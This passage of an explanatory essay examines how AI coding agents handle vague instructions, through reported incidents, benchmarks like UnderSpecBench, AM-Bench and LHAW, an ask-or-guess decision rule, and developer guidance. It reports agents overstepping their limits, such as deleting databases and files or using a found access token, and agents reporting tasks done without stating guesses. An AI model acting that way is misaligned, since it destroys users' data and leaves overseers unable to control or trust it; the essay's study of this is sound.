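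*Coding Agents Are Guessing* uses the incident as an example of an underspecified instruction. The agent was reportedly working on the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, and nothing in the instruction confined it to that copy. The missing restriction can only be part of the explanation. Crane wrote that the agent afterwards listed the safety rules it had broken, so it had apparently received some. The token also let it do far more than the job required. Baba Aissa (2026) reports in *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* that many people online blamed Crane himself.

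Unlike a chatbot's suggestion, an agent's guess takes effect at once. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported in September that a Claude Code agent had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. At that speed, even a user who is watching has little time to step in.

Many users see only the end result of an agent's work. Suppose someone asks an agent to delete an old backup and it deletes the wrong one. The agent can truthfully report that it deleted a backup, and the user may not discover the mistake until they need the backup that's gone.

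### Acting on the wrong thing

UnderSpecBench, the benchmark in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, measures how often agents make such mistakes. It has 69 families of software maintenance tasks, such as deleting an outdated branch of a code repository, restarting a service or silencing an alert. Each is modelled on a documented incident, security flaw or feature of a tool, and each has one correct action. The researchers varied the wording of the instruction along three axes:

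- Intent clarity has four levels. The clearest states exactly what to do, and the others make it harder to tell whether the user wants the agent to act now.
- Target certainty also has four levels. They run from the full name of the object to a phrase like "the old one", which fits several objects.
- Blast radius, the reach of a possible mistake, has two levels. The instruction places the action either on a contained system or on a shared one, where an error would affect other people and be hard to undo.

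This gives 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 wordings per task and 2,208 in total. The system, tools and correct action stayed the same under every wording. After each run, a program compared the system with its earlier state to check whether the agent had hit the wrong target, for example by deleting a neighbouring branch, or exceeded the scope of the task, for example by deleting the right branch with a command that also clears other files.

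The paper's best-known result is that between 55.8% and 67.8% of runs contained at least one violation. Its abstract presents this as a share of all runs, and its introduction as a share of the runs in which the agent acted. The detailed results show that the introduction is right. With Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code, for example, 21.4% of all runs were fully correct and 27.0% contained a violation. The agent therefore acted in 48.4% of runs, and

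27.0 / 48.4 ≈ 55.8%

The table gives both shares for all five combinations of model and harness.

| Model and harness | Agent acted | Violations, share of all runs | Violations, share of runs with an action | Agent asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Code | 48.4% | 27.0% | 55.8% | 44.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenCode | 47.7% | 27.9% | 58.5% | 38.3% |
| Codex-5.1-mini, Codex | 48.1% | 32.6% | 67.8% | 31.8% |
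| Codex-5.1-mini, OpenCode | 57.5% | 32.2% | 56.0% | 10.5% |
| DeepSeek V4, OpenCode | 83.0% | 46.3% | 55.8% | 1.7% |

Across all runs, 27.0% to 46.3% contained a violation. DeepSeek V4 had the most violations mainly because it acted most often, and it also had the most fully correct runs (36.8%). The paper also reports how often the agent did nothing relevant, but those figures can't be right as defined, since adding them to the other two outcomes gives 115% or more. The shares in the table don't depend on these figures.

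The researchers switched off confirmation prompts, so the agents could run any command without a person's approval. The figures therefore don't predict how often accidents happen when someone checks each step. Checking may catch less than it seems to, though. The paper cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts. Most of those requests may deserve approval, but people who approve nearly everything can easily miss one that doesn't.

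An unclear target did the most harm. When the instruction named the object in full, 67.9% of the runs in which an agent acted were fully correct. When the instruction was vaguest about the object, only 8.6% of such runs were fully correct, and in 75.1% the agent acted on a wrong object. Nobody could reliably pick the right object from a phrase that fits several, so those agents' mistake was to act instead of asking. Even with the full name, agents exceeded the scope in 31.4% of runs. Unclear intent did less harm, lowering the share of correct runs from 50.9% to 29.4%.

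The agents acted almost as often on shared systems (64.0% of runs), where a mistake could spread, as on contained ones (65.5%). These figures include clear instructions, for which going ahead on a shared system can be right, so a comparison of only the instructions with an unclear target would be more informative. Still, an agent that weighed the possible damage should have held back more often on shared systems.

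How often agents exceeded the scope also depended on the type of task, ranging from 16.0% of runs on managing software releases to 59.8% on deployment and traffic control and 77.2% on infrastructure and monitoring. The paper's explanation is that a release task usually changes a single object, while a change to traffic routing or alert settings can affect everything that shares them.

The models in these tests were small or cheap, and stronger models may be more careful, but the problem persists in newer releases. In July, Antipov (2026) reported in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a production database for a test one, and that backups saved only part of the data.

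### A missing goal and a missing rule

An instruction can also leave out what the user wants done, or what the agent must not do. To compare these cases in AM-Bench, Huang and colleagues adapted 48 tasks from two existing benchmarks and wrote seven versions of each, one with a complete instruction and six with an ambiguous or missing goal, context or constraint. They ran every version three times with five models in four harnesses, for a total of 20,160 runs. An agent succeeded if it completed the task and respected every constraint in the complete instruction.

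| Instruction | Completed the task | Respected the constraints | Succeeded | Asked a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Ambiguous goal | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 13.2% |
| Missing goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 31.8% |
| Ambiguous context | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 11.7% |
| Missing context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 15.6% |
| Ambiguous constraints | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 5.8% |
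| Missing constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% |

When the instructions lacked a goal, the success rate fell from 76.5% to 12.5%, but most of these runs did no harm. Some of the failures were good behaviour, because nobody answered the agents' questions and an agent that asked what to do and waited for a reply counted as having failed. To estimate how much answers might have helped, Huang and colleagues assigned each run that asked a question the average result of the same agent with complete instructions. This raised the success rate with a missing goal to 36.6%.

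That estimate is generous, because it assumes that every answer would have supplied all the missing information. It also leaves out the many runs that stopped without asking. For example, with GLM-5.3 in the Codex harness, 112 of 141 runs with a missing goal broke no rules but didn't finish the task, and the agent asked a question in only 55 of them.

When the instructions omitted the constraints, agents completed 77.5% of tasks, slightly more than with complete instructions, but every completed run broke a rule. Checking only whether the tasks were finished would have missed these violations.

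It is fair to blame an agent for breaking some unstated rules but not others. A new employee who finds a colleague's key should know, without being told, not to use it to clear out a storeroom. The PocketOS agent did something similar with the token it found, so it is reasonable to blame it even if its instructions never mentioned tokens. But a new employee can't know that the company has stopped using last year's price list unless someone tells them.

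Most people would probably also fail the AM-Bench tasks that leave out constraints. In one task, the agent has to find three possible times for a meeting and draft an invitation. In the complete version, the agent is forbidden to open protected profiles or a "validation packet", and the tool descriptions include warnings that these contain private information and aren't needed. The version with missing constraints removes both the ban and the warnings, and adds an instruction to use any readiness or validation material that appears useful. An agent that opens the packet is following its instructions, but the benchmark still counts this as a violation.

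The zero result therefore shows only that agents don't infer a ban the user left out, at least when the request invites the banned action, and not that they are reckless. A more informative test of caution would remove both the ban and the invitation but keep the warnings. An agent that then opened the packet would have ignored a visible sign that it was private.

The version with ambiguous constraints comes closer to this. It tells the agent not to retrieve clearly secret material and to decide whether it needs the profile. However, the tool descriptions present the profile and the packet as part of the normal submission process, so an agent could open them in good faith. The agents broke a rule in more than half of these runs. I would put more weight on the fact that they raised a question in only 5.8% of runs, even though they knew that some material was off limits.

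### When a question would get an answer

The agents in these two benchmarks had little to gain from asking. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, gave agents a tool for putting questions to a simulated user. Their method starts with a complete task and asks a language model to find details that could be removed. The model rates how badly the task would suffer without each detail and how easily an agent could guess it, using 0, 0.5 or 1 for both:

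priority = criticality × (1 − guessability)

The name of a file that the agent must create scores 1 × (1 − 0) = 1, because the agent cannot discover it. The name of an input file might score 0.5, since the agent could find it by listing the folder. The method then deletes the detail or replaces it with vaguer words. For example, in an instruction to colour a spreadsheet's header sky blue, it can remove the colour or replace it with "an appropriate color".

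Next, agents attempt each shortened task several times. If they always fail, the missing detail is critical. If they sometimes succeed, it matters less, and if they always succeed, they can apparently infer it. The method also tries to discard cases where the deletion created a different task. For example, deleting the ages from a request for all users aged 18 to 34 leaves a complete request for all users.

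The final set has 285 shortened tasks from three benchmarks. The table shows how often five models asked the user a question, with the gain per question in brackets. This gain is the rise in the percentage of tasks solved when the agent could ask, divided by the total number of questions.

| Model | Using software tools (MCP-Atlas) | Office work (TheAgentCompany) | Repairing code (SWE-Bench Pro) |
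|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% (0.07) | 87% (0.04) | 81% (0.08) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% (0.15) | 48% (0.08) | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% (0.17) | 79% (0.04) | 11% (0.00) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% (0.16) | 18% (0.24) | 12% (0.06) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% (0.15) | 32% (0.10) | 0% (0.00) |

Other counts in the paper imply slightly lower rates for MCP-Atlas, from 44% to 93%, with the models in much the same order.

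On MCP-Atlas, letting the models ask questions raised the scores of both Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 by 32 points. Sonnet asked 186 questions and GPT-5.2 about 480, so Sonnet gained more than twice as much from each. But a model can also have a high gain per question because it asks too few questions. Gemini 3 Pro has the highest gain per question in the table, 0.24 on office work, yet asking helped it solve only about four more of the 85 tasks (4.8 percentage points). On code repair, GPT-5.2 asked in most runs and rose from 69% to 91%, while Sonnet rarely asked and gained nothing.

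How often an agent asks questions also depends on how the prompt describes the user. When the prompt described a user waiting to help, Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions on MCP-Atlas. When it described a busy executive whom the model should interrupt only to avoid a factual failure, Sonnet 4.5 asked 124. The benefit of asking also fell, from 25.6 to 16.7 points on a measure that gives credit for partial progress. Whether having fewer interruptions was worth the lost progress depends on how much each interruption disrupts the user.

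LHAW tested models from late 2025. *MultiVerse* (Yang, Gun and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5, on errands that involve several online services. In one, a woman asks her assistant to reply to her husband's email and suggest a different time for dinner. Her preferred time isn't in any of her apps, so the agent has to ask her. The prompt for such tasks tells agents to search the apps first and then ask for anything they can't find.

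Even so, 29.5% of attempts ended without a reply from the user. Only 4.7% of these succeeded, usually because the agent's default happened to match the right answer or the apps contained a clue to it. When the user did reply, 50.5% of attempts succeeded. Part of that difference may be because stronger models also ask more often. GPT-6 Astra consulted the user in 96.2% of attempts and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 47.7%.

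These figures count any reply from the simulated user, including replies to messages that never requested the missing information. The researchers read 30 first messages from Claude Fable 5, and 22 of them requested it. In some of the others, the model had guessed a value and reported that the task was finished. Such a report can still help if it states the guess, because the simulated user may correct a wrong value while it can still be changed.

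The 29.5% probably overstates how often agents fail to ask in everyday use. The task writers designed the tasks so that consulting the user would be the difficult part, and they kept only tasks that a randomly chosen model had failed without the writers' guidance.

### Which gaps agents notice

In AM-Bench, agents asked a question in 31.8% of runs with a missing goal but only 4.9% of runs with missing constraints. In UnderSpecBench, agents asked more often as the target became less certain, but how far a mistake could spread made little difference. The paper suggests that an unclear target gives the agent an obvious question to ask. For example, an agent that sees three old branches can ask which one the user means. A shared system makes a mistake more harmful but doesn't add anything the agent needs to find out.

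Vague intent had a less consistent effect. Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code asked questions in 30.2% of runs at the clearest level, 63.1% at the third and 49.6% at the vaguest. An agent may find it harder to phrase a question when it can't tell what the user wants. In AM-Bench, however, a missing goal prompted more questions than any other gap, perhaps because those requests often contained no task at all, such as one that named a file but not what to produce.

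LHAW suggests that agents can also notice a missing constraint if they need it to continue. Its constraints are mostly details such as a spending limit or the number of items to list, whereas AM-Bench's are mainly bans. On MCP-Atlas, Claude Opus 4.5's success rate with a constraint removed was 36.7%, and it rose to 77.5% when the model could ask questions. An agent told to list the "top customers" must decide what "top" means to do the work, but it can finish the list without learning that one of the files was confidential.

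Agents sometimes notice a gap in their instructions and search for the answer instead of asking. In AM-Bench, agents used about 69% more tokens when the context was ambiguous than when the instruction was complete, probably because they were comparing possible sources. Searching makes sense when the answer is in the files. If only the user knows it, the search wastes time and may turn up something that only looks like an answer.

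Removing a detail may be less harmful than making it vague. In one trial, Gemini 3 Flash solved 29.6% of office tasks after LHAW deleted details and 19.2% after it replaced them with vague words. Pu and colleagues suggest that a phrase like "the file" leads the model to guess confidently, while an obvious gap may prompt it to ask a question. AM-Bench found the opposite, with lower success for missing information than for ambiguous information in all three areas. Its tasks with missing information often lacked much more than a single detail, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

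### How much the harness matters

The same model can behave very differently in another harness. In UnderSpecBench, Codex-5.1-mini asked a question in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's Codex harness but in only 10.5% in OpenCode, where it more often described what it would do and then stopped. The paper suggests this may be because the Codex harness makes asking the user an obvious option, but it didn't test this.

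The extra questions didn't make the agent safer. Violations occurred in about 32% of runs in both harnesses, and fewer runs were fully correct in Codex (15.5%) than in the other harness (25.3%). The agent asked more often in cases where it would otherwise have stopped or acted correctly, and it kept guessing in about as many of the other cases as before.

AM-Bench's larger variation between harnesses comes almost entirely from NullClaw, where agents asked a question in 26.6% of runs with incomplete instructions. The averages for the other three harnesses were between 8.5% and 10.7%. Without NullClaw, the choice of model made more difference than the choice of harness. NullClaw's effect also varied by model. DeepSeek V4 Pro asked in 47.3% of runs in NullClaw and 3.0% in OpenClaw, but GPT-5.6 Sol asked less often in NullClaw than in OpenClaw.

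MultiVerse compared a bare harness, which only runs the model in a simple loop, with four that people use in practice. Average success with the four was only 0.05 points lower than with the bare one, but the differences were much larger for individual combinations of model and harness. On tasks that required information from the user, the OpenHands harness raised Claude Sonnet 5's success by 10.3 points and lowered Claude Opus 4.6's by 10.7. On one of these tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol asked the user for the missing information in the bare harness and got it. In OpenClaw, it made more than 150 tool calls in each run, searching the services for something that only the user knew.

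## When should a system ask, and when should it assume?

Suppose a user asks an assistant to draft an email telling a colleague that the user can't make Thursday's meeting, but doesn't say how formal it should be. Later the user types, "Delete the old backup," and the folder contains two old backups. Both times, the assistant can act on its best guess or ask. A wrong guess would do far more harm in the second case, so the assistant should be much surer before acting.

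### The basic rule

Let *p* be the probability that the assistant's best guess is what the user wants. A right guess gains the user *G*, a wrong one loses them *L*, and a question costs them *c*. These three must be in the same unit, such as minutes of the user's time. On average, guessing is worth

*pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*

If the answer always leads to the right action, asking is worth *G* − *c*. The assistant should therefore ask when *G* − *c* is larger than the value of guessing, which simplifies to

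(1 − *p*)(*G* + *L*) > *c*

The left side contains both *G* and *L* because a wrong guess does damage and also leaves the user without the result they wanted. With the payoffs from the block-building game Build What I Mean, the rule again gives a threshold of 0.75.

Suppose that doing either of the user's tasks correctly saves them 10 minutes, and that a question costs 5 minutes, including the time it takes to get back to other work. If the email has the wrong tone, the user spends 2 minutes fixing it. Guessing then pays if

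*p* > 1 − 5/(10 + 2) ≈ 0.58

If the assistant deletes the wrong backup, the user spends 1,000 minutes, or about 17 hours, rebuilding the data. Guessing then pays only if

*p* > 1 − 5/(10 + 1,000) ≈ 0.995

An assistant that is 90% sure of both an email's tone and which backup to delete should write the email but ask about the backup. Guessing the tone saves 8.8 minutes on average, compared with 5 for asking, while guessing which backup to delete loses 91 minutes on average.

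A system that asks whenever its confidence falls below a fixed level will therefore get one of these cases wrong. A threshold of 80% lets it delete a backup it should have asked about, while one of 99.5% makes it ask about the tone of nearly every email. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, criticise fixed thresholds for this reason and have the agent weigh the expected benefit of each question against the effort of answering it. They tested this method on Twenty Questions, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives, including fixed thresholds, by up to 1.36 points of utility when the penalty for asking was high. A real product would still need an estimate of how much a question burdens its users, which is harder to obtain than a penalty set for an experiment.

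### Which question to ask

The rule compares asking with guessing, but an instruction may have several gaps. Decision theorists measure a question's worth by its value of information, which is how much better the asker can expect to do after hearing the answer. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) points out that a question has no such value if its answer doesn't change what the agent believes, what it is allowed to do, or how good its possible actions are.

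A question can remove a lot of uncertainty and still not be worth asking. Suppose an assistant is ordering a gift. The user seems equally likely to want any of eight wrapping papers, and the assistant is 90% sure that the gift should go to the recipient's home rather than their office. Choosing the wrong paper would be as bad for the user as losing 1 minute, and choosing the wrong address would be as bad as losing 50.

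| Open detail | Uncertainty removed by asking | Expected loss avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Wrapping paper | 3 bits | 0.9 minutes |
| Address | 0.47 bits | 5 minutes |

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) presents an assistant called REVOIR. It keeps a set of beliefs about what the user intends, simulates how well it would do with and without an answer, and asks only if the improvement outweighs the burden of asking. An assistant that instead tried to reduce its uncertainty as much as possible would also ask questions whose answers barely improved its help.

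*From Questions to Decisions* (2026) uses a calculation to test whether agents choose good questions, which usually requires someone's judgement. In its benchmark, Ask2Decide, an agent has to draw up a plan from a brief and some records, while a simulated operator holds notes about today's conditions that aren't in the records. Each task is an optimization problem, so a program can compute the best plan with and without each fact and work out how much the agent would lose by not knowing it.

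For example, the operator of a delivery depot might know that one loading bay is closed. If the best plan never uses that bay, the agent gains nothing by asking about it. The operator answers only questions about a specific object, so the agent can't ask whether there is anything it should know. This method suits problems with a computable best answer. It is harder to apply to writing an email, because few people could say exactly how much worse a slightly stiff tone makes it.

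### Stating an assumption instead

A system can also go ahead and tell the user what it assumed. This doesn't make the guess any more likely to be right, but it can make a wrong guess cheaper. Let *d* be the probability that the user notices the mistake in time because the system stated the assumption, and let *r* be the cost of putting it right. The expected loss from a wrong guess is then

*L*′ = (1 − *d*)*L* + *dr*

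Suppose an agent is booking a hotel with free cancellation and guesses the arrival date. If the date is wrong and the traveller finds out at the front desk, sorting it out takes 200 minutes. If the confirmation starts with "I assumed you arrive on 3 July", 90% of travellers with a different date notice and spend 4 minutes changing it. The average time lost to a wrong guess falls from 200 minutes to 23.6.

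The table applies the same calculation to the email and the backup, again with *G* = 10 and *c* = 5. In the email case, the user reads the draft anyway, but a wrong tone takes a minute less to fix if the system states which tone it assumed. In the last row, the user always notices the mistake, but only after the backup is gone.

| Task | Loss if silent | Guess if *p* exceeds | Loss if stated | Guess if *p* exceeds |
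|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft email | 2 | 0.58 | 1 | 0.55 |
| Hotel with free cancellation | 200 | 0.976 | 23.6 | 0.851 |
| Permanent deletion | 1,000 | 0.995 | 1,000 | 0.995 |

Stating the assumption helps most with the hotel, where a mistake is expensive, easy to miss and easy to reverse. It helps little with the email, because the user can already see the tone. It doesn't help with the deletion, because *r* is as large as *L*. Telling the user "I assumed you meant the March backup" helps only if they can still restore it.

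An agent can sometimes give the user time to correct a wrong assumption. If it moves the backup to a folder that empties after 30 days instead of deleting it immediately, stating the assumption becomes useful because the user can still reverse the mistake. It could also announce the deletion and wait an hour for an objection, but that works only if the user reads the message in that time.

A stated assumption can be better than a question, as in the earlier example of the China trip, where 90 of 100 travellers needed no visa and ten did. Asking all 100 about their passports would take 500 minutes, at 5 minutes each. Reading the line "This assumes you can enter China without a visa" might take each of them 6 seconds, or 10 minutes in total, and it gives the ten who need a visa a reason to check before they travel.

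But each extra assumption the system lists makes the others easier to overlook. If the itinerary opened with twenty assumptions, including that the traveller likes noodles, *d* would fall for all of them. A system should therefore state the assumptions that would cause serious problems if wrong and that the user would find hard to spot.

### When the answer doesn't settle the matter

So far, the answer to a question has always led to the right action. In practice, users misread questions, and a system can misunderstand the reply. If the system still does the wrong thing with probability ε after asking, it should ask only when

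1 − *p* > ε + *c*/(*G* + *L*)

The appendix to *CAPTURE* (2026) proves a rule for an agent that must decide whether a change in a user's stored preferences is genuine or the result of tampering. The agent should ask the user when its own chance of error exceeds the penalty for asking plus the error rate of the user's answer. The proof assumes that the answer is equally likely to be wrong in either direction, and it doesn't estimate how accurate real users' answers are.

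Even a small ε matters when the possible loss is large. If asking about the backup still leads to the wrong deletion 1% of the time, its value is

10 − 0.01 × 1,010 − 5 = −5.1

Asking and then deleting is now worse than doing nothing, and so is guessing unless *p* exceeds 0.990. An assistant that is less sure than that should leave both backups alone or find a better question. If asked "Which backup, the first or the second?", the user may pick the wrong one because their screen lists them in a different order. Giving each backup's date and size might cut the error rate to 0.1%, and asking would then be worth about 4 minutes.

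Questions can be underspecified too, like the block-building model's question about "the stack" when there was more than one.

### Users who don't know yet

The rule also depends on the user having an answer. A first-time visitor to China who is asked whether they want a relaxed or a busy week may not know what either would be like. They might say "relaxed" to get past the question, and the system would treat that hasty reply as a firm preference. The visitor might later wish they had seen more.

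Here, a draft often works better than a question. The assistant can show one day with two sights and another with five, so the traveller has something concrete to react to. Drafting text takes little effort and leaves every option open. An agent about to book non-refundable trains has to find out what the traveller wants another way, for example by showing the timetable before it pays.

Other users make a firm request that they may later regret. OpenAI's Model Spec of 29 October 2026, quoted at length in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), includes the example of a user who wants to send an angry email. The model can raise the likely consequences and help the user reflect, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what the user will eventually want as a decision the user has already made. The model shouldn't act on a high *p* in that case, because *p* would measure its confidence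 about a choice that still belongs to the user.

A system may also need permission even when it knows what the user wants, just as an employee who is certain that a manager would approve a payment may still need the manager's signature. The employee learns nothing about what the manager wants by asking, so the question has no value under the basic rule. *Proactive Service Agents* therefore counts a change in authorization as a separate reason to ask.

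### Users who tire of questions

A fixed *c* is realistic for one question but not for ten. Suppose the China itinerary has five gaps, and the expected loss from guessing is 40 minutes for the visa, 12 for the budget, 8 for the pace, 4 for food and 3 for hotel style. If *c* is 5 minutes for every question, the first three are worth asking about. If *c* starts at 5 minutes and rises by 3 with each question, only the visa and the budget are, because *c* reaches 11 by the third question. A system that asks about food first uses up some of the user's patience before it gets to the visa.

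Tired users also give worse answers. The high approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts suggests that people who see many requests may start to agree without reading them. Asking then becomes more burdensome and the error rate ε rises, so a trivial question can make a later, important one less effective. Putting several questions in one message helps if the system can identify them in advance.

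An agent often can't tell at the start of a task that an instruction is ambiguous. If told to delete the old backup, it may learn that there are two only after opening the folder. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), which studies the timing of questions in long tasks, cites two older findings about people at work. Adamczyk and Bailey showed in 2004 that the effect of an interruption depends on when it arrives, and Mark and colleagues measured in 2008 the burden of recovering from a badly timed one. An early question may concern something that turns out not to matter, while a late one may come after the agent has built hours of work on a wrong guess or the user has gone home. The one-step rule ignores this because it treats *L* and *c* as constant throughout the task.

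### Models that are confidently wrong

Everything above depends on *p*, and the system has to estimate it. Suppose a model is 99.9% sure which backup the user means, but is right in only 95% of such cases. It expects to gain about 9 minutes by guessing, so it doesn't ask. In fact it loses

0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 1,000 = −40.5

minutes on average, when a question would have gained 5. The same overconfidence about the tone of an email does no harm. Guessing is really worth 9.4 minutes there instead of the 10 that the model expects, and it still beats asking. Errors in *p* matter most for the actions where a mistake is most expensive.

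Those are also the cases in which *p* is hardest to check. To be 95% confident that a model picks the right backup more than 99.5% of the time, a developer would need about 600 test cases without a mistake, and those cases would have to resemble the ones that arise in use. Sampling the model repeatedly doesn't help much, because a model in semantic collapse gives the same wrong answer every time.

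When a permanent deletion could apply to more than one target, a fixed rule that the agent must always ask is therefore safer than calculating whether to ask, although it wastes 5 minutes whenever the model would have been right. The harness can enforce this rule by blocking the command until the user approves it, even if the model is sure it doesn't need to ask. The rule should cover few actions, or users will approve these requests without reading them too.

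### What developers tell their models

Instead of giving their models this formula, developers publish documents that describe how a model should read instructions and when it should check with someone. Three recent ones are OpenAI's Model Spec (October 2026 version), Anthropic's constitution for Claude (January 2026), and Microsoft's draft code of conduct (September 2026).

OpenAI and Anthropic both warn against reading instructions too literally and against guessing too freely at what the user wants. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) want Claude to interpret instructions "neither too literally nor too liberally", while attending to the goals behind a request and the person's unstated standards. OpenAI's new Spec contrasts a model that follows instructions "only literally" with one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The first is of little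 use in cases the user didn't foresee, and the second replaces the user's judgement with its own.

This is close to the difference between a default and an inference, but not the same. A model can be too liberal because it infers too much, as when it rewrites an essay after concluding that the author secretly dislikes the argument, or because it rewrites every essay that way by default. Both companies want the model to use evidence about the user. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models which take more consequential actions need to understand people's intentions well enough to handle situations their instructions don't address.

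#### OpenAI

OpenAI has expanded its guidance on gaps over several versions. According to its *Model Release Notes*, the September 2025 update added two principles for agents. An agent should act only within a scope it has agreed with the user, explicitly or implicitly. It should also minimize and disclose irreversible actions, and prefer reversible approaches. In the terms used above, the second principle lowers *r* and raises *d*.

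The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Spec has the most direct guidance on assumptions. OpenAI told its models to identify actions that depended heavily on assumptions about the user's goals, and to ask clarifying questions as appropriate. When a user's intent was unclear, they were to give an answer that worked under several readings or make a safe guess, and in either case to state their assumptions.

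The October 2026 version reorganizes the Spec around five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection on how conversations, memories and other context should inform the model's view of what a person wants. In Mowshowitz's summary, a model should cover the possible readings of an ambiguous request if it can, and otherwise ask for clarification or offer a safer alternative. It should check with the user when it expects they might not endorse their request on reflection.

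According to two of the changes Mowshowitz reports, models should use what they know about a user without overriding the details of the request, and should work that knowledge in silently or naturally where possible. Doing so silently makes conversation smoother, since few people want to hear which of their past messages led to a restaurant suggestion, but it also hides the assumption. If an agent remembers that Lena lost her files when her laptop broke and silently puts her passport scan online, she gets no chance to say she would have preferred an encrypted folder. The argument for stating assumptions that would do harm if wrong applies to inferred values as much as to defaults.

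OpenAI also moved the principle on controlling and communicating side effects from the Spec's highest level of authority to the user level, so a user can explicitly switch it off. Mowshowitz regrets this, although he notes that it may change little in practice. He also complains that in many of the Spec's new examples, several principles support the same answer, so the examples don't show a model what to do when principles conflict. Deciding whether to ask or assume often involves such a conflict, because a question protects the user's control but takes up their time.

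#### Anthropic

Anthropic's constitution, dated 21 January 2026, relies more on judgement. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character with OpenAI's principles and rules. Still, the constitution's advice on long autonomous tasks comes close to the calculation above. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that waiting for a person can waste a lot of time, so they want Claude to look for ways to avoid this, such as asking someone a question while it keeps working, or making its choices clear and easy to reverse. They say that pausing for confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay just before a destructive action.

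When a system makes a choice clear to the user and easy to reverse, it is stating an assumption with a high *d* and a low *r*. The constitution therefore allows Claude to fill many gaps without asking, but discourages it from filling them silently on long tasks.

#### Microsoft

Microsoft released a draft code of conduct for its AI models on 14 September 2026. The 37-page draft is meant to guide the development of the company's own models from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (Reuters, 2026) links the draft to growing concern in the industry about keeping future AI under human control. According to *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, 2026), the draft places human control above finishing a task and requires a model to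 fail a task rather than work around the rules.

This is a ranking, whereas the basic rule weighs one downside against another. If an action would bypass human control, no value of *p* is high enough to justify it, as if *L* were infinite. The ranking settles what an agent should do when it finds an access token that nobody told it to use, but it helps much less with ordinary gaps in instructions. An agent that silently guesses a spreadsheet's header colour, or picks the wrong backup from a folder it has permission to clear, hasn't bypassed anyone's control.

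#### One request under three documents

None of these documents guarantees how a model will behave. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", and Microsoft had not yet used its draft in training.

For the email, the documents would probably all lead a system to write the draft and let the user change it. The backup case is harder, especially if the user adds, "and don't bother me with questions." Anthropic's guidance favours pausing before the deletion, or taking a reversible step such as moving the backup elsewhere. Microsoft's ranking favours obeying the person in charge, but that person has asked for two things that may conflict. Under OpenAI's new Spec, the user may switch off the principle on side effects, but only explicitly, and it isn't obvious that this request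 does so. The user may have been thinking of questions about file names, and may not know that there are two old backups. The instruction not to ask is also underspecified, and a wrong guess about what it covers could lose the user 1,000 minutes.

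## Can models be taught to resolve gaps better?

Someone looking at a company's accounts for 2018 and 2019 asks a model, "What was the operating loss carryforward amount?" The accounts give a figure for each year. The model has to notice that the year is missing and then ask for it, which are separate skills. A model that replies "Could you provide more context?" may have noticed the gap, but it doesn't ask for the year, so the user may just repeat the question.

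Most attempts to teach these skills use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many replies, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to give replies like those that scored well. What the model learns depends on how the developer scores replies that ask the user a clarifying question.

### What a prompt can do

Telling a model to ask questions is easier than training it to. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, asked a question on only 0.8% to 10.8% of vague requests. A prompt that encouraged questions raised Qwen3.5-27B's rate from about 2% to 38.4% on one set of vague requests and 47.2% on a vaguer set. But it also raised the rate on complete requests from 1.6% to 42.8%, so the model asked more often without getting much better at telling when it needed to.

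In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found a similar problem with Qwen2.5-7B on questions about financial tables. A prompt that made the model ask for clarification every time lowered its score from 0.31 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. When another prompt let the model choose, it asked for clarification on 33% of the ambiguous questions and 41% of the clear ones.

The prompted model's questions were also sometimes too general. When it asked for more context about the carryforward, the simulated user repeated the request and the model gave a wrong total. The simulated user had instructions to push back on vague questions, though, and a real user might have mentioned the year.

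### Scoring a question by what the reply changes

Li and colleagues' training method, CIGAsk, works in four steps:

1. The model learns the format from about 1,300 example conversations. After this step alone, it still never asks.
2. It attempts each training question five times and can ask up to three clarifying questions in each attempt. GPT-4o plays the user and knows which reading is the intended one.
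3. After each clarifying question, a reference model that stays frozen during training estimates the probability of the correct answer twice, with the user's reply and without it.
4. The clarifying question earns a reward based on the difference:

gain = log P(correct answer | with the reply) − log P(correct answer | without the reply)

Suppose the reply "2019" raises the probability of the correct figure from 0.4 to 0.8. The gain is log 2, or about 0.69, which the method multiplies by 0.3 to give a reward of 0.21. If the user only repeats the question, the probability hardly changes and the reward is close to zero. The reference model stays frozen so that the same exchange earns the same reward throughout training. When the model in training did the scoring, it finished with a score of 0.61 on the financial questions, compared with 0.80 when the frozen model did.

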